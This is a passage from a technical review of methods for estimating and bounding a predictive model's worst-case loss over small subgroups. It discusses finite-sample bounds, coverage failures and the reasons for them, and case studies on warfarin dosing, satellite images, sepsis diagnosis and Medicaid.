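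For treatment effects, researchers often look for double robustness, meaning an estimate still approaches the truth if either the outcome model or the propensity score is wrong, but not both. Jeong and Namkoong say that their estimate lacks this property because it also relies on the function that selects the worst subgroup. Kallus proves a version of it, but assumes that the separate treatment-effect model used to select the subgroup is right. Someone evaluating a predictive model has only the error model, so no second model can make up for a poor ranking.

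One-sided validity also depends on selecting the right share of people. In the population with losses spread evenly between 0 and 0.40, suppose that every prediction is 0.50 too high and that q̂ selects 18% of people instead of 20%. The selected people have an average loss of 0.364, but the formula assigns the inflated threshold of 0.828 to the missing tenth of the group. The resulting estimate is 0.41, well above the true worst-case loss of 0.36. An evaluator can avoid this by reporting the selected group's average observed loss together with its actual share.

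With a single split of the data, the error model and the threshold determine the group before the evaluator looks at any held-out loss, so the ordinary confidence interval for a group chosen in advance applies. The interval's lower limit is also a lower limit for the worst-case loss at the group's actual share.

### Bounds for a finite sample

The results so far concern large samples, and a rate condition doesn't specify how large the sample must be. Li and colleagues therefore also prove finite-sample bounds. These don't require the density condition, but they assume that all losses and predictions lie between 0 and some maximum B.

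One bound depends on how complicated the error model's class of functions is. For each fold, with probability at least 1 − 3γ, the distance between the corrected estimate and W_α is at most

(CB/α)(√r + √(K log(2/γ)/n)) + (2/α)‖μ̄ − μ‖

Here K is the number of folds, γ is a failure parameter that the evaluator chooses, and C is a constant whose value the paper doesn't give. The function μ̄ is the best in the class, and ‖μ̄ − μ‖ is its root-mean-square distance from the true conditional loss. The complexity of the class is measured by r. VC dimension is a standard measure of how intricate a pattern the functions can fit. For a class with VC dimension v, r is roughly v·log(n/v)/n, where n is the number of fitting cases.

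With 10,000 cases, five folds, γ = 0.05, losses between 0 and 1, α = 5% and C = 1, the term containing K is 0.86. For a simple class with a VC dimension of 10, the complexity term adds 1.83. The bound therefore allows an error of 2.7 even if the class contains the true function, although the worst-case loss can't exceed 1.

For large classes such as deep networks, r becomes enormous, so Li and colleagues offer another bound that they call dimension-free:

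(2/α)(√[D(μ̂) − D(μ̄)]₊ + ‖μ̄ − μ‖ + CB(2K log(2/γ)/n)^(1/4))

D is the mean squared error on the held-out fold. With the same numbers, the last term alone is 40 × 0.246, or about 9.9, so the bound is uninformative. Reducing that term to below 1 would take about 94 million cases, and reducing it to 0.05 would take about 15 trillion. The stated probability is 85% for γ = 0.05, but the proof in the appendix gives 1 − 5γ, which is 75%.

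"Dimension-free" means that the formula contains neither the number of attributes nor the size of the error model. They affect the bound only through how well the error model predicts losses on new cases, so a very large network that predicts well incurs no penalty for its size. More attributes still usually require more data, because losses become harder to predict and the first two terms grow.

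An evaluator can't fully calculate those two terms either. The distance ‖μ̄ − μ‖ depends on the unknown conditional loss, and the best function μ̄ is also unknown. Li and colleagues point out, however, that D(μ̄) is at least the lowest squared error that any function in the class achieves on the held-out fold. If a network is large enough to fit that fold perfectly, this minimum is zero, and the evaluator has to use all of D(μ̂). In the four-group population, a perfect error model has a mean squared error of 0.087, which would make the first term 11.8.

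The bounds are loose partly because their proofs don't use orthogonality. Li and colleagues bound the error of the plug-in part and the size of the correction term separately, each by the error model's average mistake divided by α, and then add the two bounds. This makes the bound for the corrected estimate twice as large as the one for the plug-in estimate, even though the correction is meant to reduce the plug-in error and largely cancels it.

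A finite-sample lower limit on the worst-case loss is much easier to obtain than an upper limit. Suppose the evaluator fits the error model on half of the 10,000 cases and uses it to select 250 of the other 5,000. If losses are between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, implies with 95% confidence that the group's true average loss is no more than 0.077 below its observed average. This holds for any error model, and the worst-case loss at the group's true share is at least as high as the group's true average loss.

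## Why the intervals fail for small subgroups

A confidence interval for a small subgroup may be correct but too wide to support a conclusion, or it may be narrow and miss the true worst-case loss. An evaluator can see the first problem from the width. The second is harder to notice because the mistakes that cause it often leave the standard error unchanged and sometimes reduce it.

### The width that no method can remove

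The worked example for the confidence interval had 10,000 cases with losses of 0 or 1, a worst-case loss of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.30. The table below uses the same figures and varies only α. Its last column uses Jeong and Namkoong's sample-size formula for detecting a difference of 0.05, with a one-sided 5% test and 80% power.

| Minimum share α | Cases in the worst group | Standard error | 95% margin | Cases needed to detect 0.05 |
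|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 0.011 | ±0.022 | 3,100 |
| 5% | 500 | 0.022 | ±0.044 | 12,400 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.050 | ±0.098 | 62,000 |

At α = 1%, the interval runs from about 30% to 50%, which is too wide for most decisions. Reducing α from 5% to 1% requires five times as much data for the same precision.

A better error model would barely narrow these intervals. Even if the evaluator had a correct list of the people in the worst 1%, the average loss of those 100 people would still have a standard error of 0.049, compared with 0.050 in the table. The other 9,900 cases help only if the evaluator assumes that similar people have similar losses.

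On the least favourable problems, the error of any estimator is therefore at least of order 1/√(αn). *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) proves a limit of the same order for training. For any training algorithm, there is a problem on which it needs at least 1/(αε²) cases, up to a constant and the squared range of the losses, to get within ε of the lowest achievable tail average. That theorem is about choosing a model and about the tail of the observed losses, but the list of 100 people shows why evaluating a fixed model is no easier.

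### A small pocket that the error model smooths away

Assuming that similar people have similar losses can produce a narrow interval that misses the true worst-case loss. Suppose a model errs on 60% of a subgroup that makes up 1% of the population, and on 10% of everyone else. At α = 1%, the true worst-case loss is 60%.

The evaluator has 10,000 cases and uses a decision tree as the error model, which divides people into groups called leaves and predicts the average loss in each. To avoid fitting noise, the evaluator requires every leaf to hold at least 5% of the data. At best, the whole pocket ends up in one leaf with four times as many ordinary people. The average loss in that leaf is 20%, so the tree predicts 20% for everyone in it.

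This leaf has the highest prediction, but it is five times the size of the group the evaluator needs. If the evaluator breaks the tie at random, the selected group is a random fifth of the leaf, with 100 cases and about 20 errors. The estimated error rate is then near 20%, with a 95% interval from about 12% to 28%, but the true rate is ten standard errors away from the estimate.

The correction term doesn't help, because the tree's prediction for the leaf is right on average. The standard error doesn't reveal the problem either, since at 0.040 it is smaller than the 0.049 the evaluator would get from the real pocket. With a million cases and the same rule about leaves, the interval would shrink to between 19% and 21%.

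The same tree gives the right answer at α = 5%, because the worst 5% of the population consists of the pocket and four times as many ordinary people. An error model that is adequate for one subgroup size can therefore be useless for a smaller one.

Allowing smaller leaves solves the problem only if there are enough data. With five-fold cross-fitting on 10,000 cases, a leaf of 1% contains 80 fitting cases. The pocket would have about 48 errors and a typical leaf about 8, so the tree would easily find the pocket. With 1,000 cases, a leaf of 1% contains only 8 fitting cases. Even if one leaf matches the pocket, there is a 41% chance that the pocket has four or fewer errors, and a 39% chance that at least one of the other 99 leaves has four or more.

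### When small mistakes matter more

An error model can also make many small mistakes instead of one large one. If no prediction is off by more than δ, mistakes near the threshold can lower the corrected estimate by up to about fδ²/α, where f is the density of the conditional loss at the threshold. The standard error is roughly √(V/(nα)), where V is the variance of the losses in the worst group. Measured in standard errors, the shift is therefore up to about

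fδ²·√(n/(αV))

For fixed δ and V, whether this grows as α shrinks depends on the shape of the upper tail. The shape matters through f, which measures how many people have a conditional loss close to the threshold.

| Upper tail of the conditional loss | Density at the threshold | Shift in standard errors as α shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| Ends abruptly, as with an even spread | Constant | Grows as 1/√α |
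| Thins out in a straight line to a maximum | Proportional to √α | Stays the same |
| Thins out exponentially | Proportional to α | Shrinks as √α |

An even spread is the least favourable of the three because the cases do not thin out toward the highest losses. With 10,000 cases, conditional losses spread evenly between 0 and 0.40, and no prediction off by more than 0.01, the largest possible shift is 0.12 standard errors at α = 20% and 0.23 at α = 5%.

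The growth eventually stops because, with the right share selected, mistakes of at most δ can lower the estimate by no more than 2δ, while the standard error keeps rising as α shrinks. In this example, the largest shift is 0.33 standard errors at α = 1% and 0.13 at α = 0.1%. If δ stayed at 0.01, a shift of 0.33 standard errors would still leave coverage at about 94%.

For small subgroups, however, δ is unlikely to stay that low. With 8,000 fitting cases, the worst 1% is about 80 cases. Even if we knew exactly who belonged to this group, the estimate of its average loss would have a standard error of about 0.055. If predictions can be off by 0.05, the shift at α = 1% can reach two standard errors, which would reduce coverage to about half. The shift gets this large only in the unlucky case where the predictions are too low for the worst group and too high for people just below it.

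### Ties and gaps in the conditional loss

With discrete attributes, many people have exactly the same conditional loss, and the threshold may equal that shared loss. *Welfare at Risk* (Lambros and Melo, 2026) bounds the effects of policies on the people they harm most and gives the general rule for outcomes with ties. Applied to losses, the rule is that the tail average lies between the mean loss of everyone at or above the threshold and the mean loss of everyone strictly above it.

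In the earlier population of four groups, C makes up 15% of people and has a loss of 0.20, while D makes up 5% and has a loss of 0.40. At α = 10%, the threshold is C's loss. The mean loss is 0.25 among people at or above the threshold and 0.40 among people strictly above it, while the worst-case loss is 0.30.

An interval can be invalid even when the definition handles ties. Suppose the evaluator fits the error model on 5,000 cases, calculates the estimate on another 5,000, and selects everyone at or above the threshold. This selects all of C and D, twice as many people as α allows. Any error in the estimated threshold moves the result by the same amount in the opposite direction. The reported standard error is 0.0275, but the true one is about 0.031 because the threshold comes from only 750 people in C, so a nominal 95% interval covers the true value about 92% of the time.

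With five-fold cross-fitting on all 10,000 cases, the interval is instead too wide. The errors in the five thresholds largely cancel against the losses in the held-out folds. The standard formula doesn't account for this, so it gives a standard error of 0.0195 when the true one is about 0.013.

Kallus remarks that when the conditional values are discrete, the threshold is easier than usual to estimate, except at a few values of α. This is true if the evaluator knows those values, but in this example the evaluator has to estimate C's loss, and any error in that estimate carries over to the threshold.

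Subbaswamy and colleagues add a tiny random number to each prediction, which fixes this example by selecting only a random third of C. Threshold errors then have no first-order effect, and the standard error reported with the single split, 0.021, is correct. A small drawback is that different random numbers select different people and change the estimate. The evaluator can avoid this by including everyone in C with a weight of one third, which also reduces the standard error to 0.018. Neither version can separate people to whom the error model wrongly gives the same prediction, such as those in the 5% leaf.

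A gap in the error rates causes a different problem. If the error model is perfect and α = 1%, the worst subgroup is exactly the pocket with a 60% error rate, and any threshold between 10% and 60% separates it from everyone else. But the number of people from the pocket in a fold of 2,000 cases varies, with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of about 4.

Li et al. minimise over the threshold again in every fold. If a fold has only 15 people from the pocket, the estimator fills the other five places with people whose predicted loss is 10%. If it has 25, the extra five cannot raise the estimate above 60%. These errors only lower the estimate, so averaging over the folds does not cancel them, and the expected estimate is 55.6%, almost a full standard error too low. Fixing the threshold beforehand at a value inside the gap, as both Kallus and Subbaswamy et al. would, removes this bias. The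 two estimators differ more here than they do when conditional losses vary smoothly.

In theory, the gap matters only when α exactly equals the pocket's true share. In a sample of this size, it also matters when α is close to that share, because the pocket's share of a fold often differs from its true share by a fifth or more.

Bootstrap intervals are not a general solution. In *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) study a classifier trained for the worst mixture of several data sources. They find that its coefficients may not follow a normal distribution, even in large samples. This can happen when the sources are very similar, which makes the worst mixture unstable, or when one source gets nearly all the weight. Standard bootstrap and subsampling methods fail in these cases. They instead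 construct intervals from perturbations of the problem, and prove that these keep their coverage while their length still shrinks at the usual 1/√n rate. The intervals are for the classifier's coefficients, so an evaluator would need a new derivation to use the idea for a worst-case loss.

### Too few errors, or a few enormous losses

The normal approximation also needs enough informative cases in the selected group. Suppose an evaluator has 2,000 cases and sets α = 1%, which selects 20 cases, and the true worst-case loss is 5%. The model has a 36% chance of making no errors on those 20 cases. If it makes none, the estimated loss and the observed variance are both zero. Uncertainty about the group's boundary adds a margin of at most about 2 percentage points, so the interval excludes the true value. Coverage therefore can't exceed 64%, even with a perfect error model.

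An exact binomial interval, which does not use the normal approximation, runs from 0 to 17% after no errors in 20 cases. This interval is wide but valid for the selected group. It doesn't account for the possibility that the wrong group was selected, so its upper limit is not an upper limit for the worst-case loss.

When data are scarce, the normal formula can give an interval that is too narrow, whereas methods with a strict coverage guarantee can give a very wide one. Conformal prediction, for example, uses past prediction errors to put a range around a single new outcome. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out that the standard method returns an infinite range when the required confidence is so high that fewer than one past error is expected to fall beyond the limit. An infinite range has no practical use, but it doesn't give a false impression of precision.

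Errors can be scarce even in a large dataset. Subbaswamy and colleagues tested models for diagnosing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, on 10,000 patients from a hospital where 2.1% of emergency visits involved the disease. They held disease status fixed, so the worst 10% of patients contains about 21 with sepsis. If a model misses half of these cases, its miss rate has a standard error of 11 percentage points. The overall accuracy looks far more precise because nearly all of it comes from patients without sepsis. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) also reports that its estimates for patient subgroups were imprecise, and that it may have lacked the power to detect differences, because the groups were small and the events rare.

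When losses have no upper limit, a subgroup's average loss may depend on a handful of cases. Suppose that in the worst group, a dosing model's squared error is 1 for 99.5% of patients and 200 for the rest, so the true average is about 2. A sample of 100 patients from this group has a 61% chance of containing none of the large errors. The estimate would then be 1, with a very narrow confidence interval.

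*On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) bounds the excess loss of a model trained to minimise a tail average when losses have such heavy tails. It assumes only that the average of the loss raised to the power 1 + λ is finite. The bound shrinks roughly as 1/√n when λ = 1, but only roughly as n^(−1/3) when λ = 0.5, where halving it takes eight times as much data. In both cases, the bound contains a factor of 1/α.

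Li and colleagues extend one of their finite-sample bounds to losses that are sub-Gaussian, meaning that large values are about as rare as in a normal distribution. Squared errors do not meet this condition even when the prediction errors are normally distributed, because squaring makes large values more common. Capping the loss at a maximum chosen in advance makes the interval more reliable, but the interval then applies to the capped loss, which understates the harm from very large errors.

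### Pockets smaller than the minimum share

An evaluator can also overlook a badly served group even when the interval is narrow and correct. With the 1% pocket, the true worst-case loss is 60% at α = 1%, 20% at α = 5% and 12.5% at α = 20%. An evaluator who sets α at 20% would see a result only slightly above the average of 10.5%, because the loss is by definition averaged over the worst fifth of the population, which dilutes the pocket.

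*Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) derives a formula for this effect. Suppose everyone has the same low loss b except for a fraction of the population smaller than α. Written for losses, the formula is

W_α = b + (average loss − b)/α

In this situation, the tail average is just the ordinary average rescaled, so it adds no information about which subgroup has the errors. At α = 5%, a 1% subgroup with a 60% error rate gives the same result as a 2.5% subgroup with a 30% error rate. Plotting the worst-case loss at smaller values of α would distinguish them, but the intervals would be as wide as those for a 1% subgroup.

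People who are missing from the data don't contribute to the estimate. Lambros and Melo partly address changes in the population by calculating the worst tail average over all populations within a chosen statistical distance of the one studied, so their bound can allow for larger shifts than α alone does. But this distance is infinite for any population that includes a kind of person absent from the original. If a hospital's test data contain no children, the bound can't be used to judge how the model performs on a children's ward, whatever distance is chosen.

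### Collecting more of the right data

The most direct way to narrow a wide interval is to collect more cases from the group that the error model selects. For a group with a loss of 0.40, a standard error of 0.011 requires about 2,000 cases. If the group makes up 1% of the population, random sampling would need 200,000 cases to include that many. But attributes are often known before outcomes, so the evaluator can look for people who meet the selection rule and obtain outcomes only for them. When adding these cases to the original sample, the evaluator has to weight them down to the group's true share.

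*Tail-Influence Sampling* describes a more general way to allocate samples, based on how strongly each group influences the tail average. But when failures are rarer than α and the formula above applies, the best allocation for the tail average is also the best for the ordinary average. The evaluator would then have to choose a smaller α before targeting the tail could help.

Targeted collection can also correct an error model that is roughly right. In the example with the 5% leaf, 2,000 new cases from the leaf would include about 400 people from the pocket, enough for a new error model to separate them. But if the pocket made up only 0.2% of the population, it would raise the leaf's average loss from 10% to 12%. The average loss in a leaf of 400 fitting cases varies by about 1.5 percentage points by chance, so the evaluator might well collect the new data somewhere else.

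Some researchers generate extra test cases instead of collecting them. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023) compares estimates from synthetic and real test data, and finds that the synthetic data gave a smaller error in the worst case. This may help with groups that resemble the rest of the population. But if the generator's training data includes only a few people from an unusual subgroup, it has to rely on data from similar people outside it, which is the same smoothing that hid the subgroup from the decision tree. Treating thousands of synthetic cases as real would also make the standard error far too small.

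Extrapolation is another way to handle small samples. Extreme-value theory fits a curve to the k largest observations and extends it beyond the data. *Accurate Bayesian inference for tail risk extrapolation in time series (2025)* constructs intervals for quantiles so extreme that the sample may contain no observations beyond them. These intervals have the right coverage only if the mismatch between the true tail and the fitted shape shrinks faster than 1/√k. The approach also requires an observable tail, but losses of 0 or 1 have no tail to extend, and the evaluator never observes the conditional loss. Extrapolating from the error model's predictions would carry their mistakes further into the tail.

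### Reporting only what the data support

An evaluator can fit several error models with different settings, such as trees with large and small leaves. If the models select different people and give very different estimates at a small α, at least one of them is unreliable there. Agreement is weaker evidence of reliability, since all the models use the same attributes and the same few cases. Jeong and Namkoong found that their worst-case estimates changed little between three kinds of outcome model, but they didn't test α below 20%, and they expect instability when α is "exceedingly small".

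Reporting the highest of several estimates would introduce a new selection effect. With five error models, the evaluator can instead calculate a one-sided 99% lower limit for the group each model selects and report the highest limit. If each limit has its stated coverage, all five hold at once at least 95% of the time.

A lower limit remains valid even if the error model ranks people badly. In the example with the 5% leaf, the upper end of the 12% to 28% interval is wrong, but the worst-case loss is above 12%. The lower limit is therefore enough to show a problem, but not to certify the model.

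An evaluator making a safety claim can decide in advance on the smallest α to report. Li and colleagues advise choosing α based on the size of the dataset and the complexity of the attributes. Three requirements limit how small α can be. With 10,000 cases and the variance from the worked example, a margin of ±5 percentage points requires an α of at least about 4%. If the error model is the tree with large leaves, it cannot isolate a group smaller than 5% of the cases. The selected group also needs enough errors for the normal approximation, and a common rule of thumb is to expect at least ten. If the worst-case loss might be as low as 5%, this means 200 selected cases, or an α of 2%. The evaluator would then report nothing below an α of 5%, the largest of these three minimums.

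This limit keeps the evaluator from making unsupported claims, but it gives no assurance about how the model performs on smaller groups. If performance on a group that makes up 2% of patients matters, the evaluator has to specify that group and test the model on a separate sample of its members.

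## What the method has found on simulated and real data

The most direct test of the method is a simulation, where researchers can calculate the true worst-case loss and compare it with the estimates.

### A simulation with a known answer

Li and colleagues simulated cases with five independent attributes, each following a standard normal distribution. The label is usually the sign (+1 or −1) of a weighted sum of the attributes, but it is reversed in the 5% of cases where the first attribute is above 1.645. A model that follows the usual rule therefore does badly on this rare group. The model under test is a fixed linear rule. Its hinge loss is zero when a prediction is right by a margin of at least 1, and rises linearly as the margin falls below 1 and the prediction becomes wrong. Z contains only the first attribute.

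To find the true worst-case loss at α = 30%, the researchers drew 150,000 values of the first attribute and averaged the loss over 100,000 simulated cases for each value. The result was 0.647. They then estimated it from samples of 1,000 to 256,000 cases, doubling the size each time, with 40 repeats. They used half of each sample to fit the error model (gradient-boosted trees) and the other half to compute the estimate. The estimates approached the true value as the samples grew.

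This is an easy test, because the error model only has to learn a curve in one attribute. The rare group is also much smaller than α, making up at most a sixth of the worst 30%, so the simulation doesn't show whether the method can isolate a small pocket of errors.

The published curve probably shows the plug-in estimate too. The paper labels it with that estimate's symbol, and the 2021 conference version by Li and colleagues, which had no correction term, included a similar simulation.

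An estimate can also converge to the true value while its confidence interval covers that value less often, because the bias may shrink more slowly than the standard error. A plot of the estimates would show only the convergence.

### Warfarin doses

Li and colleagues compared four models that predict a patient's warfarin dose: linear regression, ridge regression (which adds a penalty on large coefficients), random forests and gradient-boosted trees. Earlier research on the same 4,788 patients had found that a linear model had a lower average error than several more complicated methods. Li and colleagues tested whether the linear model also performed well on the patients for whom predictions were worst.

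With every patient characteristic in Z, the linear model's worst-case loss stayed close to that of the other models at every subgroup size down to 5%. But all four models did much worse on small subgroups. Their mean squared error on the worst 5% was up to six times the average, which makes the root mean squared error up to about 2.4 times as large.

The comparison between models is more convincing than the factor of six. Five per cent of the 4,788 patients is 239 people, and five per cent of the test data must be fewer, because some patients were needed to train the dosing models. With so few patients and so many characteristics, the error model could easily overfit or smooth too much, and the plug-in estimate corrects for neither. The 2021 version by Li and colleagues reports the same factor of six from the plug-in estimate alone, so the figure is an average of the error model's predictions,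 and the guarantee that a high corrected estimate reveals a real problem doesn't apply to it. Averaging the observed losses of the selected patients would be a simple way to check it.

Even if the factor is right, a better model may not be able to reduce it, because some patients may need doses that no model could predict accurately from the recorded characteristics. All four models would then have a high loss on those patients, which is consistent with their similar curves.

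### Choosing a model for future satellite images

In their other study on real data, Li and colleagues tried to predict from old data which model would do best on new data. The models sort satellite images into 62 types of land use and were trained on 76,863 images from 2002 to 2013. The researchers estimated each model's worst-case loss on 11,483 other images from the same years, then checked its performance on 22,108 images from 2016 to 2018.

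Three of the models were pretrained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and then trained on the satellite images. Two of them are DenseNet-121 networks, one trained to minimise the average loss (ERM) and the other trained with an added penalty meant to favour patterns that hold across different settings (IRM). The third is a DPN-68 network.

The fourth model averages the weights of two versions of CLIP, which learned from 400 million pairs of images and text. The original version classified 19.3% of the satellite images correctly, and the version trained further on satellite images classified 70.2% correctly. The average gives 40% to the further-trained version, so that the combined model is about as accurate as the other three. All four models were already in the 2021 version of the paper, so they are old by 2026 standards.

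| Model | Accuracy, old images | Loss, old images | Accuracy, new images | Loss, new images | Accuracy, Africa (new) | Loss, Africa (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP blend | 61% | 2.78 | 56% | 2.84 | 38% | 3.08 |
| DenseNet ERM | 61% | 2.78 | 53% | 3.50 | 33% | 5.41 |
| DenseNet IRM | 59% | 2.44 | 51% | 2.94 | 31% | 4.46 |
| DPN-68 | 61% | 2.75 | 53% | 3.55 | 31% | 5.61 |

Choosing the model with the lowest average loss on the old images would have meant choosing DenseNet IRM, which had the lowest accuracy on the new ones. The CLIP blend clearly had the lowest estimated worst-case loss, and its lead grew as α became smaller. It was also the most accurate model on the new images, both overall and in Africa, the region where all the models did worst. If the 22,108 images are independent, each overall accuracy has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, so a lead of three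 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

The ranking also held, with the CLIP blend still ahead, when the researchers changed how they defined subgroups. They tried region and year alone, all the recorded information about each image (location, cloud cover, region and year), and that information plus the true land use. They also tried replacing the land-use labels with numerical summaries of their meaning, made by putting each label into 17 short phrases and running these through CLIP's text encoder.

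Two further comparisons matched other CLIP blends with two older networks of similar accuracy. At α = 10%, the estimated worst-case loss was 3.47 for one blend against 5.05 for ResNet-18, and 3.54 for the other against 6.07 for VGG-11. The blends were later more accurate by five and three points, respectively. But every success in the study involved CLIP outperforming a network pretrained on ImageNet, so these comparisons are closer to one repeated test than to several independent ones.

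### Was it the subgroups or the confidence?

Li and colleagues equalised the models' average losses in a way that makes the result harder to interpret. The loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the right answer, so a confident mistake raises the loss far more than a hesitant one. The CLIP blend originally had an average loss of 1.6, against 2.4 to 2.8 for the other models. To remove this advantage, the researchers adjusted the blend's temperature until its average loss matched the highest among the other models. Temperature is a setting that makes a model's probabilities more or less extreme without changing which answer is the most likely.

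The later results suggest that this made the blend's predictions very low in confidence. Its accuracy was 23 points lower on the new African images than on the old images, but its loss was only 0.30 higher. For DenseNet ERM, accuracy was 28 points lower and the loss was 2.63 higher. When a model's predictions all have low confidence, none of its losses are very high, so its worst-case loss stays low even for a subgroup in which it makes many mistakes.

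As an extreme example of this effect, a model that gives all 62 land uses the same probability has a loss of 4.13 on every image, so its worst-case loss is 4.13 at every α. That is lower than the estimates for ResNet-18 and VGG-11, although such a model would be right only 1.6% of the time.

Temperature doesn't affect accuracy, so the CLIP blend really was better on the new images. It is less clear whether its low worst-case loss reflected the same strength. The evaluator also could have chosen it by average loss alone, because it had the lowest average loss before the adjustment.

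Repeating the study with a loss of 1 for an error and 0 otherwise would remove the influence of the model's confidence in its predictions. Li and colleagues leave a thorough study of this to future work, because such losses make the conditional loss harder to estimate.

They also warn that their error model may underestimate the highest conditional losses, because its predictions were much less extreme than the observed losses, especially for DenseNet ERM. They argue that an underestimate would favour CLIP's rivals, making the comparison conservative. But they acknowledge that the predicted and observed losses aren't directly comparable. The model predicts an average over similar images, which is always less extreme than the losses on single images, so even a perfect error model would show a gap.

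### What the error bars measure

The captions of the warfarin and satellite figures describe the error bars as 95% confidence intervals over 50 random runs. Such bars show how much the result varies when the analysis is repeated with different random seeds, which can change how the data are split and how the error model is fitted. The interval derived in the theory instead measures how much the estimate would vary if the evaluator drew a new sample from the population.

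The difference can be large. In the earlier example with 10,000 cases and α = 5%, the derived 95% interval had a margin of ±0.044. If repeating the analysis on the same cases gives estimates with a standard deviation of 0.010, the average of 50 runs has a margin of only ±0.003, and the average of 5,000 runs has a margin of ±0.0003. The evaluator could make this margin as small as desired by adding runs, without collecting any new cases.

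For warfarin, each run may also have split the patients differently between training and testing, in which case the bars would reflect some of the differences between patients. But every run would still use the same 4,788 people, so the bars couldn't show how the result would change with other patients.

An evaluator can compare two models properly by taking the difference between their scores for each case, as Kallus does for two subgroup sizes. The only change is that each model needs its own error model and threshold.

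### Sepsis diagnosis at two hospitals

Subbaswamy and colleagues did plot the derived 95% interval in their study of models for diagnosing sepsis. The data came from 278,947 emergency visits to one hospital over four years. They held out 10,000 patients for evaluation and trained random forests on the rest, using vital signs, laboratory tests, age and sex. They estimated how accurate the main model would be if doctors ordered tests differently for the same kinds of patients.

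The researchers checked the estimate against data from a second hospital in the same network. The patients in its 96,574 visits were similar in age to those at the first hospital, and 39% were women, compared with 42% at the first. But its doctors ordered a blood lactate test for 23% of patients instead of 11%, and this difference led the researchers to choose α = 39%. They expected accuracy at the second hospital to be no lower than the estimated worst case for a subgroup of that size. Accuracy was lower than at the first hospital, roughly equal to the estimated worst case, and well inside the 95% confidence interval.

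The result is consistent with the theory, but the close match is partly a coincidence. In the worst case, the extra tests go to whichever patients make the model least accurate, and a real hospital has no reason to order tests that way. If testing were the only difference, accuracy at the second hospital should usually have been higher than the worst case.

Part of the drop may also have occurred because sepsis was more common at the second hospital, at 2.8% of visits compared with 2.1% at the first. A model that never diagnosed sepsis would be 97.9% accurate at the first hospital and 97.2% at the second, whatever tests the doctors ordered. The estimated worst case excludes this effect because it holds the proportion of patients with sepsis fixed.

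The researchers also knew the second hospital's testing rate when they chose α. This is reasonable for checking the method, but an evaluator preparing for an unknown hospital would have to guess that rate.

Subbaswamy and colleagues then used the method to compare models. They had trained another random forest to be less sensitive to testing habits, by weighting the training patients so that test orders were nearly unrelated to age, sex and disease. This model was significantly more accurate than the first when each was evaluated on its own worst subgroup and that subgroup made up 10% or less of patients.

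They also compared the main model with qSOFA, a simple bedside score based on breathing rate, blood pressure and alertness. The main model was significantly more accurate at every subgroup size, even though the comparison used the subgroups where it did worst. They conclude that the main model is safe relative to the standard of care under many testing patterns. Accuracy is a poor basis for that conclusion when so few patients have sepsis. A model that never raised an alarm would be about 97.9% accurate in all of these subgroups and would miss every case. The comparison would be more useful with a loss that counts a missed case as much worse than a false alarm.

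Among the worst subgroups, the smaller the subgroup, the weaker the link between having sepsis and getting the test. The researchers infer that the model would do worse at hospitals that test patients widely instead of selectively, and suggest that developers could warn users about this. Doubling the testing rate reduced accuracy only slightly.

### The same estimator for treatment effects

Jeong and Namkoong applied the corrected estimate to Medicaid, using 82,993 survey responses from 2009 and adjusting for 396 characteristics. On average, enrolling in Medicaid made people more likely to have seen a doctor in the previous two weeks, an effect significant at the 99% level. The effect was no longer significant over the least favourable 80% of people. If the variance is similar, the standard error for a group of that size is only about 12% larger than for the full sample, so the wider interval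 alone would probably not explain the change.

In later surveys, the average effect also stopped being significant. Groups with larger effects, such as Hispanic people and recent immigrants, had become a smaller share of the population. This fits the warning from the 2009 data, but the effect of Medicaid on a given kind of person may also have changed over the decade, and the method doesn't cover that kind of change.

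The result was more reassuring in the other example, a survey experiment with 20,783 responses. Americans were more likely to say that the government spends too much on "welfare" than on "assistance to the poor". The difference remained significant for every subgroup size down to 20%. The worst-case estimates were similar for samples of 5,000 to 20,000 people, even though the estimated effects for particular kinds of people varied widely.

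In the French job-counselling study by Kallus, a hypothetical move from private agencies to a public one would raise the share of people who found work within six months by an estimated 1.22 percentage points (90% interval −0.35 to 2.8). But for a subgroup of about 56% of people, the estimated effect was negative, and the 90% interval excluded zero. This interval is pointwise, so it doesn't account for the search across subgroup sizes that led to the 56%.

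The finding also depended on which attributes Kallus used. With only age, leaving school early, African origin and living in the Paris region, there was no significant sign of harm.

### The evidence on coverage

None of these experiments tested coverage, which requires many samples from a population whose worst-case loss is known. The single success at the second hospital can't replace such a test, because an interval with a true coverage of only 50% would still contain the right value half the time. The accuracy there also isn't the quantity that the interval is meant to contain.

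The simulation by Li and colleagues had most of what a coverage test needs, including a known true value, but 40 repeats would be too few. If the true coverage were 95%, the measured coverage would have a standard error of 3.4 percentage points, so it would be hard to tell 95% from 90%. With 1,000 repeats, the standard error would be 0.7 points.

A useful test would also have to be harder than that simulation, with several attributes, a high-loss group about as small as α, and values of α down to 5% or lower, where the theory gives the most reason for concern. It should include a model with the same loss for everyone, because Fava found low coverage in similar cases.

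Researchers could also test the intervals on real data by treating a very large dataset as the population, drawing 1,000 samples of 10,000 cases, and checking the interval from each sample against the worst-case loss in the full dataset. That loss would be known almost exactly if Z had only a few dozen combinations. The 96,574 visits to the second hospital might be enough for a rough version of this test with broad age bands.

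Good coverage in one setting would not guarantee it in another, because coverage depends on how the losses vary with the attributes and how well the error model can learn that variation. The models in these studies predict doses, classify images or diagnose a disease, and none generates text. For a language model, Z might include the topic, language and length of a request, and the loss might come from a human or automated grader. An evaluator could test coverage in that setting by taking real requests, so that the combinations of attributes are realistic, and simulating their losses from a known function of those attributes.

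## Other ways to bound performance across groups and shifts

The tail-average method covers every subgroup above a minimum size, but it can only certify a model if the error model ranks people well. To avoid depending on an error model, an evaluator can list the groups to check in advance. An evaluator can also measure the size of a shift differently if the 1/α limit on reweighting poorly describes the shifts of concern.

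### Bounds for many listed groups at once

Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, calculate a confidence limit for the average loss in every group on a list, so that all the limits hold together with a stated probability. Their procedure uses the bootstrap:

1. Redraw the test data with replacement, keeping the sample size the same.
2. For every group, compare the average loss in the redrawn data with the average in the original data, and scale the difference to allow for the group's size.
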